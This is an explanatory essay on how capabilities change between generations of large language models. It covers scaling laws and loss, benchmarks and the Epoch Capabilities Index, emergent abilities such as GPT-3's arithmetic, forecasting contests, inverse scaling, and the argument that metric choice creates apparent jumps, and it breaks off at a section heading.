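# Unexpected capability jumps between generations of large AI models, and the cost of training them

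## What a model generation is and what counts as an unexpected ability

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The chatbots and coding assistants of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run on these models. A generation is a new main version of a developer's model, usually built with more computation or a better training method than the last. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-6 in 2026. Before a developer commits to training a new model, its researchers can estimate fairly well how much better the model will predict text. They know much less about which new things it will be able to do, and some of its abilities surprise the people who built it.

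### How developers make a model

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. The list for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, has 201,088 tokens, according to its model card. A model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns the tokens so far into probabilities for the next one. A large model has billions or trillions of parameters. They start out random, and nobody sets them by hand.

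Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a real passage. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how to adjust each parameter to make the actual next token slightly more likely. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Programmers write the learning procedure but not the facts or skills the model learns, which is why CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed".

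Wei (2024), in the lecture slides *Intuitions on Language Models*, offers an explanation for how guessing what comes next in a text can teach a model so much. A model needs a fact about the world to guess the name that follows "Biden married", and grammar to guess that a comma comes after the name. Some words can't be guessed, but a model that works through enough text practises millions of these small tasks at once. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence this process produces.

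Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model answers and acts. Part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's reasoning models learn this way to think at length before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. A harness is the ordinary code that calls the model, passes it tools and handles its answers.

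A new generation can change any of these. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an interview with the team behind that model, says that each whole number in OpenAI's version numbering once stood for roughly a hundredfold scale-up, which makes a half number about tenfold. The numbers no longer track pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in how well they predict text straight after pretraining, so nearly all the progress between them came from post-training. A change of token list between the two may distort the comparison somewhat. OpenAI's announcement of the next generation, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model act as its developer intends) together.

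### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. For pretraining there is a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Backpropagation takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more.

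*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule puts its training compute at 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is within about 2% of the team's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, which they set to match that of an earlier model, Gopher. The rule ignores some smaller terms, and it leaves out post-training and all the experiments before the final training run. Estimates of a run's cost in money often start from the same figure.

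Models trained with the same amount of compute can also differ in ability. Chinchilla was trained with the same number of operations as Gopher but had a quarter as many parameters and learned from about five times as much text. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

### Loss and how to read a scaling law

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every other token, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

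If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, that token contributes 1.39 to the average. A probability of 0.5 would contribute 0.69, and a probability of 1 would contribute 0. A model that gave each of the 201,088 tokens in the gpt-oss list the same probability would have a loss of about 12.2. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

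The test text has to be new to the model, or the loss partly measures memorization. OpenAI uses its own internal code, which its staff know is not on the web. Losses from different developers are hard to compare because the loss depends on the test text and the token vocabulary.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to compute, model size or data. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that loss fell as a power of each of the three, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. For compute the exponent was about −0.05. Hoffmann and colleagues later used a form that separates what training can improve from what it cannot:

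L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the constants come from the fit. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because human writing is not fully predictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. One shrinks as the model grows, and the other shrinks as the amount of training data grows.

Suppose the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.05. Kaplan and colleagues fitted that exponent to the whole loss, so its use here is only illustrative. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. These returns are poor but regular. The points lie on a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, so a developer can fit the line to small,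 cheap models and extend it to an expensive one.

The first fits were wrong about how to divide compute between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by a little over three times. Loss can also fall smoothly with compute but unevenly over time, because better data and methods lower the whole curve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses figures OpenAI has published for 13 of its models and finds that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI concedes it measured loss on a small amount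 of text.

### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss doesn't measure which tasks a model can do, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be a few hundred science questions or bugs in real software for the model to fix. A benchmark is informative only for a limited time, because good and bad models alike score near zero while it is too hard and near the top once it is too easy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says benchmarks usually become too easy, or saturate, after one to three years, so no single benchmark can track models from 2020 to 2026.

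The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the group's way round this. It joins the results of many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into one score per model. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fit estimates the difficulties from the scores. Many models have results on several benchmarks, and if the same models do well on one and badly on another, the fit gives the second a higher difficulty. Chains of these overlaps make it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

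A benchmark's slope affects whether steady progress looks like a jump. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI, the best models gained about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that pace, a steady rise in the index takes the expected ARC-AGI score from 20% to 80% in under a year, and anyone who watched only that benchmark might well report a jump.

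The ECI scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by Epoch AI, so only differences between models carry meaning. Because it combines so many tests, the index covers more than its rivals but is harder to interpret, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method, says that a single number cannot really capture a model's capabilities, and its data support this. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a software repair benchmark, while on a benchmark that uses images several of them did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI and still excel in its field, and developers can inflate a score by training towards the benchmarks.

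### Three meanings of "unexpected"

People who call an ability unexpected may mean that the developer did not aim for it, that nobody predicted it, or that it appeared suddenly as models grew. An ability can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

An untargeted ability is one the developer did not set out to train. A well-known case is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) gives a model two sums whose answers are one too high, 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, and asks for 8 + 3. The model follows the pattern and answers 12, although it was trained only to predict the next token. But an untargeted ability need not come as a surprise. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then tested them on books and Wikipedia. The loss there was higher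 by a roughly constant amount and fell in step with the loss on web pages, so progress on books was smooth and easy to forecast even though nobody had trained the models for books.

An ability can also be unpredicted when developers are openly working towards it. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has run forecasting contests on how well models will do at particular tasks. According to CSET, the forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated the 2022 results; their forecasts for 2023 were much better. Such forecasts can be too low even when scores rise steadily, because forecasters have to guess how large the next year's models will be and how well their developers will train them.

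Three-digit addition is the usual example of a sudden jump. Models nearly always got the sums wrong up to a certain scale, above which they quickly began to get them right. Their accuracy on individual digits rose smoothly, however, and researchers could calculate the jump in whole answers from it. The jump was therefore predictable, at least in hindsight, though researchers devised the smoother score only after they had seen the jump. In 2023 a group at Stanford argued that jumps in general come from the choice of metric.

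The term "emergent ability" overlaps with "unexpected ability". It means an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted. The term applies whether or not the developer wanted the ability.

### Why a forecast of loss is not a forecast of abilities

Loss can fall smoothly even if abilities change abruptly, because loss is an average over every token of the test text. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the one-digit answer to a sum, and a new model goes from giving the correct digit a probability of one in ten to giving it a probability of one. The loss on those tokens drops from 2.3 to zero, but the average drops by only 0.00023, which is too small to notice on a chart. A smooth average can include any number of abrupt changes, as long as they are small or happen at different times.

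In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer says that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026). But this forecast doesn't show which abilities the model will have. One member of the GPT-4.5 team said that lower loss brings greater intelligence "in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways", which doesn't help anyone plan for a particular ability. When OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

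Post-training widens the gap, because pretraining loss doesn't measure its effect. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) measures the effect across reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among models with the same loss, the ECI still rose over time about 52% as fast as it did for the best public models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a perfect forecast of loss would still miss about half of the progress.

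## 2019 to 2022: GPT-3 and the first lists of emergent abilities

In 2019, people usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of worked examples. That year OpenAI released GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested it on a range of tasks without fine-tuning. It did badly on most of them. According to Brown, Mann and colleagues in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), it scored 4% on one test of factual questions, and on a test of reading comprehension it was more than 35 points behind the best system of 2020. But it could translate a little between French and English, which was surprising because OpenAI had filtered the training text to keep only English, leaving about 10 megabytes of French by mistake.

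Larger versions of GPT-2 had lower perplexity and did better on tasks than smaller ones, which led OpenAI to train much bigger models, according to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023). In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws that gave the company a formula for how much better the bigger models would be. They also advised putting most of the compute into model size and stopping training well before the loss levelled off.

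GPT-3 followed that advice. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) cites contemporary estimates of several million dollars for the training run and gives a range of one to ten million for the largest models of the time. When Brown and colleagues found a bug in the code meant to remove benchmark questions from the training text, they could not afford to retrain the model, so they measured the overlap and flagged the affected results.

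The team also trained seven smaller models on the same amount of text, the smallest with 125 million parameters. This let them test the scaling law beyond the range in which Kaplan and colleagues had fitted it. Loss followed the predicted line, with only small deviations, over another two orders of magnitude of compute.

### Learning a task from the prompt

Brown and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a task from its prompt well enough to make fine-tuning unnecessary. They put solved examples of a task into the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, followed by an unsolved one. The model then continued the text without any change to its parameters. They called this few-shot learning. The one-shot version used a single example, and the zero-shot version used only an instruction.

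GPT-3's training did not target in-context learning, but the ability hardly surprised the people who built the model. They reasoned that a model has to absorb many skills to learn from its prompt and that larger models absorb more, so the ability might improve with scale much as loss does. They built GPT-3 partly to test that guess.

LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, illustrates the effect of the examples. Without them, nothing indicates that the passage ends with the missing word, so an ordinary language model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. A few solved examples with a blank at the end make the task clear. They raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76% to 86%, compared with a previous record of 68%. The same kind of prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 43% to 22%, so the ability to use examples depended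 on model size. Across 42 benchmarks, scores without examples rose steadily as the models grew, and scores with examples rose faster.

To check whether GPT-3 was learning from the examples or only recalling tasks from its training text, the team invented tasks that were unlikely to be on the web. In one, the model had to recover a word that had a random punctuation mark or space inserted between each pair of letters. GPT-3 got 8% right with no examples and 67% with a hundred, so it seems to have learned the task from the examples, though the team could not rule out that something similar was in the training text. No model could do a related task, spelling a reversed word the right way round.

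Most of the progress from the smallest model to the largest was gradual. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy grew smoothly with model size, and GPT-3 reached 71%, better than systems other groups had fine-tuned for that test. In another experiment, people read short news articles and judged whether a human or a model had written them. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% with GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing.

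In-context learning has become the usual way to use a language model. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) teaches it under the name prompting.

### Arithmetic by model size

Arithmetic looked different. To test it, Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems of each kind, put 50 solved examples in the prompt, and counted an answer only if it was exactly right.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
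|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% | 80.4% |

The six smaller models could hardly add three-digit numbers, and their results gave little reason to expect that the largest, GPT-3, would get 80% right. GPT-3 was right about a quarter of the time with four-digit numbers and about a tenth of the time with five-digit numbers. The team searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model was not reciting memorised sums. Its mistakes were often those of someone doing the sum, such as forgetting to carry a one.

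However, the table is weaker evidence of a sudden jump than it looks. Each model is two to three times the size of the one before, except the last, which is 13 times the size. OpenAI trained no models in between, so the figures cannot show whether accuracy jumped at a particular size or climbed steadily from 13 to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on two-digit addition had also risen sharply one model earlier, which hinted that harder sums might follow.

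### Why predictable loss attracts money and hides risks

In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published a paper on the contrast between predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. They compared the two to climate and weather, because seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. They argued that it is also hard to predict what uses people will find for a model and what text it will produce.

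"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022) describes two sudden improvements besides GPT-3's in arithmetic. The first was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to mathematics, where guessing gives 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. The second was in a family of Google models that write computer programs. The share of their programs that solved the given problem barely changed over a hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size roughly doubled, from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

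Three cases are too few to show how common such jumps are. The team's impression was that they happen on a minority of tasks but are "not especially rare", and they called for someone to count them.

Scaling laws make these models attractive to investors because they make overall performance predictable. Ganguli and colleagues say that they "de-risk" the investment. Lower loss goes with better performance on many tasks, at least on average, so a company with a scaling law can estimate what a model will cost and roughly how good it will be before spending the money, which is rare in research. The company doesn't need to know which tasks will improve, because a search engine or a writing assistant handles millions of different requests and its revenue depends on average performance.

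An average is much less useful to a safety team, which may need to know whether the next model can do one particular dangerous thing. Tests on smaller models won't reveal an ability that only large models have. Even after a model is trained, an ability may go unnoticed until someone happens to type a prompt that brings it out. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

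To show how a harmful ability might go unnoticed, the team gave language models of various sizes the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each person would reoffend. Courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS for this, and critics have found it inaccurate and racially biased. The team had not trained the language models for this task and says nobody should use them for it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. When the prompt gave the defendant's race, the model was 2.21 times as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

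In this experiment accuracy rose with model size without a sudden jump. The case is therefore better evidence that large models have abilities nobody has looked for than that abilities arrive suddenly. Undiscovered abilities may be the more serious problem for a company about to release a model, since it can't foresee even a gradual improvement in an ability nobody has thought to measure.

Ganguli and colleagues expected the incentives to build ever-larger models to outweigh the deterrents, and correctly predicted that many more organisations would build them over the next few years. When they wrote, developers in Israel, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States had already announced models of GPT-3's size or larger.

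### The 2022 list of emergent abilities

Four months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made "emergent ability" a standard term. The team searched published results on GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA and PaLM models, and listed tasks on which scores stayed near the level of guessing up to some amount of training compute and then climbed well above it. Because they were looking for jumps, their list shows that jumps occur on many tasks, but not what share of abilities arrive this way.

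Many of the entries are tasks that a model does from a few examples in its prompt. Besides arithmetic, they include unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Other entries are techniques that help large models but have no effect on small ones or make them worse. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its intermediate steps before answering, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Fine-tuning on written instructions improved a model with 68 billion parameters but harmed models with 8 billion or fewer.

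The training compute at which abilities appeared varied widely. Three-digit addition and subtraction appeared at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, in the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Better-than-chance results on MMLU required 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train the full GPT-3. Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, required 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and only the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, was trained with that much.

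A threshold in this sense is the compute used to train the smallest tested model that scored clearly above chance, and that model may still be poor at the task. For example, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 correctly answered about one in twelve three-digit addition problems.

The Word in Context benchmark is the best example of how scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and they suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both. The 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM also read in only one direction, yet it did clearly better than chance. More scale had been enough, which no one could have predicted from GPT-3's results.

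Wei and colleagues considered whether the scoring caused some of the jumps. On six tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answer instead of the share of correct answers, and found that it improved even among models whose accuracy stayed near chance. They did not think this explained everything, because some of the jumps were on multiple-choice tests, where partial credit is not an issue, and they still could not use the smoother measure to calculate where accuracy would start to rise sharply. Critics argued in 2023 that the choice of metric explains far more of the jumps than Wei and colleagues thought.

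### What became of the thresholds

The compute figures on the list are best read as what each ability required with the methods of 2022. They soon went out of date, as Wei and colleagues had expected. They had already found 14 tasks on which GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and LaMDA (137 billion) scored close to chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better despite also using less compute. They thought better training data, with more code and more languages, was a likely reason. The model size needed for instruction following fell even faster. One group first found that it took 68 billion parameters, another soon got similar behaviour from 11 billion with a different design, and OpenAI used human feedback to make a model with 1.3 billion that people preferred to much larger ones.

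Thresholds stated in parameters were even less reliable, because Chinchilla changed the understanding of how best to use compute in March 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow together, which in practice means about 20 tokens for each parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. By that rule, its compute would have been better used on a model with about 51 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher.

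This correction overturned the 2020 advice on how to spend compute but left the power law between compute and loss intact. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the error to Kaplan and colleagues' use of loss figures from early in their training runs, which made large models trained on little text look better than they were. The new rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers now often train them on far more text than the rule recommends.

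### Which tasks jump

BIG-bench is a collection of 204 tasks by 450 contributors. Its designers picked tasks they thought were beyond the models of the day, and tested models with from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by one of the contributors, reports that performance improved gradually and predictably on tasks that depend mostly on knowledge or memory, while the breakthroughs came on tasks with a brittle scoring rule and on tasks with several steps or components, where one mistake can spoil the answer.

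This suggests to a forecaster where to expect surprises, but not when. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) comes a little closer to predicting the timing. The study tested models of different sizes at points during their training on 74 BIG-bench tasks. Accuracy tracked perplexity on unseen text, whatever the size of the model. On six breakthrough tasks, accuracy rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, while on twelve others it rose gradually throughout.

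That makes the jumps look less arbitrary, because developers can forecast loss. If an ability appears at a certain loss, they should be able to use a scaling law to estimate roughly how much compute is needed to reach it. But the researchers found the value of 8 by looking at models that had already passed it, and six tasks is a small sample. For an ability that no model has yet, the corresponding value is unknown. In 2022 this was true of dozens of BIG-bench tasks, including chess and hard mathematics, on which even the largest PaLM model still scored at about chance.

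### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

By then there was some evidence of how well people could predict such things. In August 2021 Steinhardt had published the results of a contest on Hypermind, a forecasting platform, with prize pools of $5,000. The forecasters predicted the best scores that any model would reach on four benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. MATH is a set of competition problems on which the best model at the time scored about 7%.

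For mid-2022, the middle forecast was about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU. The forecasters also expected 52% on MATH by 2025, which Steinhardt found startlingly high. By the deadline at the end of June 2022, the best MMLU score was 67.5%, from Chinchilla, and the best MATH score was 50.3%, from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on scientific and mathematical text. Less than a year after the forecasts were made, the best MATH score had nearly reached the level expected for 2025.

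Steinhardt writes in *AI forecasting two years in* that the results lay in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, and that he and the specialists he had talked to also underestimated progress. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. However, progress was slower than the forecasters had predicted on a benchmark that measures how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

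Part of the miss came from the forecasting tool. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, one of the forecasters explains that Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter, and gives a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result. The forecaster thinks the MATH result would very likely have fallen outside a wider range too. Forecasters also had little to extrapolate from on MATH, since the only earlier results came from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and from GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt.

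Neither of those used the methods that made the difference. Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step, and Google's researchers had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer. Wei and colleagues list both techniques among those that help only large models, each with a threshold of 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and nobody had published either when the contest took place. To predict the result, the forecasters would have had to foresee a larger model and two new ways of using it that would work at that size, which they could not have done by extending a trend line through the existing scores.

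Forecasts have improved since. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares later predictions with results at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best model reached 40.7%. On a benchmark of real software repairs, forecasters expected 88% and the result was 80.9%. Their one large miss was in professional-level cybersecurity competitions, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%.

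## 2023: GPT-4 and the dispute over whether the jumps are real

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and said it was the company's first large model whose training performance it had accurately predicted. The next month, three Stanford researchers argued that most of the sudden jumps in the 2022 lists came from the scoring methods. If so, abilities might be nearly as predictable as loss.

### What OpenAI predicted before the run ended

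A developer can't repeatedly train a model as large as GPT-4 to find the best settings. OpenAI therefore spent two years rebuilding its training software so that small and large runs would behave alike. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that resulted from this work.

One was of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. The researchers trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted this formula to their losses:

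L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any results from it, and the forecast was very accurate.

The other forecast was of an ability. HumanEval is a benchmark of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the researchers found that the pass rate roughly followed a power law too, once they took logarithms:

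−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%, so progress on a hard problem is visible long before a model can usually solve it. The team set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others. The main error was on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

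Very low pass rates are hard to measure, so the team limited the forecast to problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, given enough attempts. The method therefore could not have predicted an emergent ability. Outsiders could not repeat the forecast because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret.

OpenAI did not describe any such forecast for the exam results that made GPT-4 famous. GPT-4 ranked in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam for American lawyers, up from the bottom 10% for GPT-3.5. The score rose less sharply, from 213 to 298 out of 400, but so many people score between those marks that the ranking jumped. Progress was uneven across exams, in a pattern that nobody could have predicted from a single figure for loss. GPT-4 got a 4 out of 5 in advanced school calculus, where GPT-3.5 had got a 1, but the two models got the same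 mark for essay writing on a graduate admissions test. GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest.

### Hindsight neglect

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. Its example came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 entries. The organisers gave 11 of them third prizes of $5,000, but did not award the $100,000 grand prize because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failure would matter in the real world.

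One of the winners, "hindsight neglect", was a task about bets. In one question, David can play a game with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The model has to say whether he made the right decision. He did not, because the game loses $46.70 on average. But the prompt begins with ten solved examples in which every good bet happens to win and every bad bet loses. A model that judges bets by their outcomes would get all the examples right and this question wrong.

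The smallest models guessed, while those trained with more than about 10²² FLOP began to score worse than chance, apparently because they had become good enough to pick up the misleading pattern. GPT-4 did well, although that trend suggested it would do even worse.

Wei, Kim and colleagues had found a precedent four months before GPT-4's release, when they tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 prize-winning tasks for *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). On six tasks, including hindsight neglect, scores fell as the models grew and then rose again in the largest model. Scores kept falling on four tasks and rose throughout on the other. The team suggested that scores fall and then rise when a task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models can ignore it and do the real one. The team did not test this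 explanation, and it doesn't predict how large a model has to be before scores rise again.

GPT-4's result is also hard to compare with those of smaller models. McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether the version OpenAI tested had been post-trained with human feedback, which the smaller models in most of their series had not. The improvement may therefore come partly from the training method as well as from scale. Results also depend on the prompt, since adding one solved example reversed or flattened the four PaLM trends that were still falling.

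Some failures persisted despite the extra scale. When asked to repeat a sentence exactly, GPT-4 corrected a spelling mistake in it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models do worse than smaller ones on between 3.9% and 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Forecasters therefore cannot always assume that performance will improve with scale.

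### How exact scoring can turn smooth progress into a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the reported jumps could appear sharp and unpredictable even when a model's answers were improving gradually.

Their argument starts with loss. Suppose the loss on each token of the correct answer falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

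L(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability p of getting that token right, so p = e^(−L). As the loss falls towards zero, p rises gradually towards 1.

Now suppose the answer is n tokens long and the scorer gives credit only if all of them are right. The chance of getting the first token right is p. If mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of getting the first two right is p × p, and every further token multiplies the result by p again:

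probability that the whole answer is right = pⁿ = e^(−nL)

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 7.5 | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

When a model's per-token accuracy rises from 0.25 to 0.5, it gets an average of two and a half more tokens right in each ten-token answer, but its exact-match score stays practically zero. A rise from 0.9 to 0.99 fixes less than one token per answer but adds 55 percentage points to the score. Counting wrong tokens would show large early gains where exact scoring shows none. Schaeffer and colleagues used a similar measure, token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

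Multiple-choice tests can also make a small improvement look like a jump. They usually give a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. With two options, a model that moves from 49% to 51% on the correct one goes from no credit to full credit. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one, would improve only from 0.26 to 0.24.

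A small test can hide early progress completely. If a model gets 0.1% of answers right, it will score zero on a 100-problem test about nine times out of ten and look as if it can't do the task at all. The jump looks even sharper if researchers have tested only a few large models.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not independent. When mistakes cluster, whole answers are right more often than the formula implies. At the extreme, if a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, its chance of a correct answer is p, however long the answer is. The formula still helps explain why OpenAI's HumanEval forecast worked. The negative logarithm of pⁿ is n times the loss per token, so if loss follows a power law, the negative logarithm of the pass rate should follow one too.

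### Three tests of the argument

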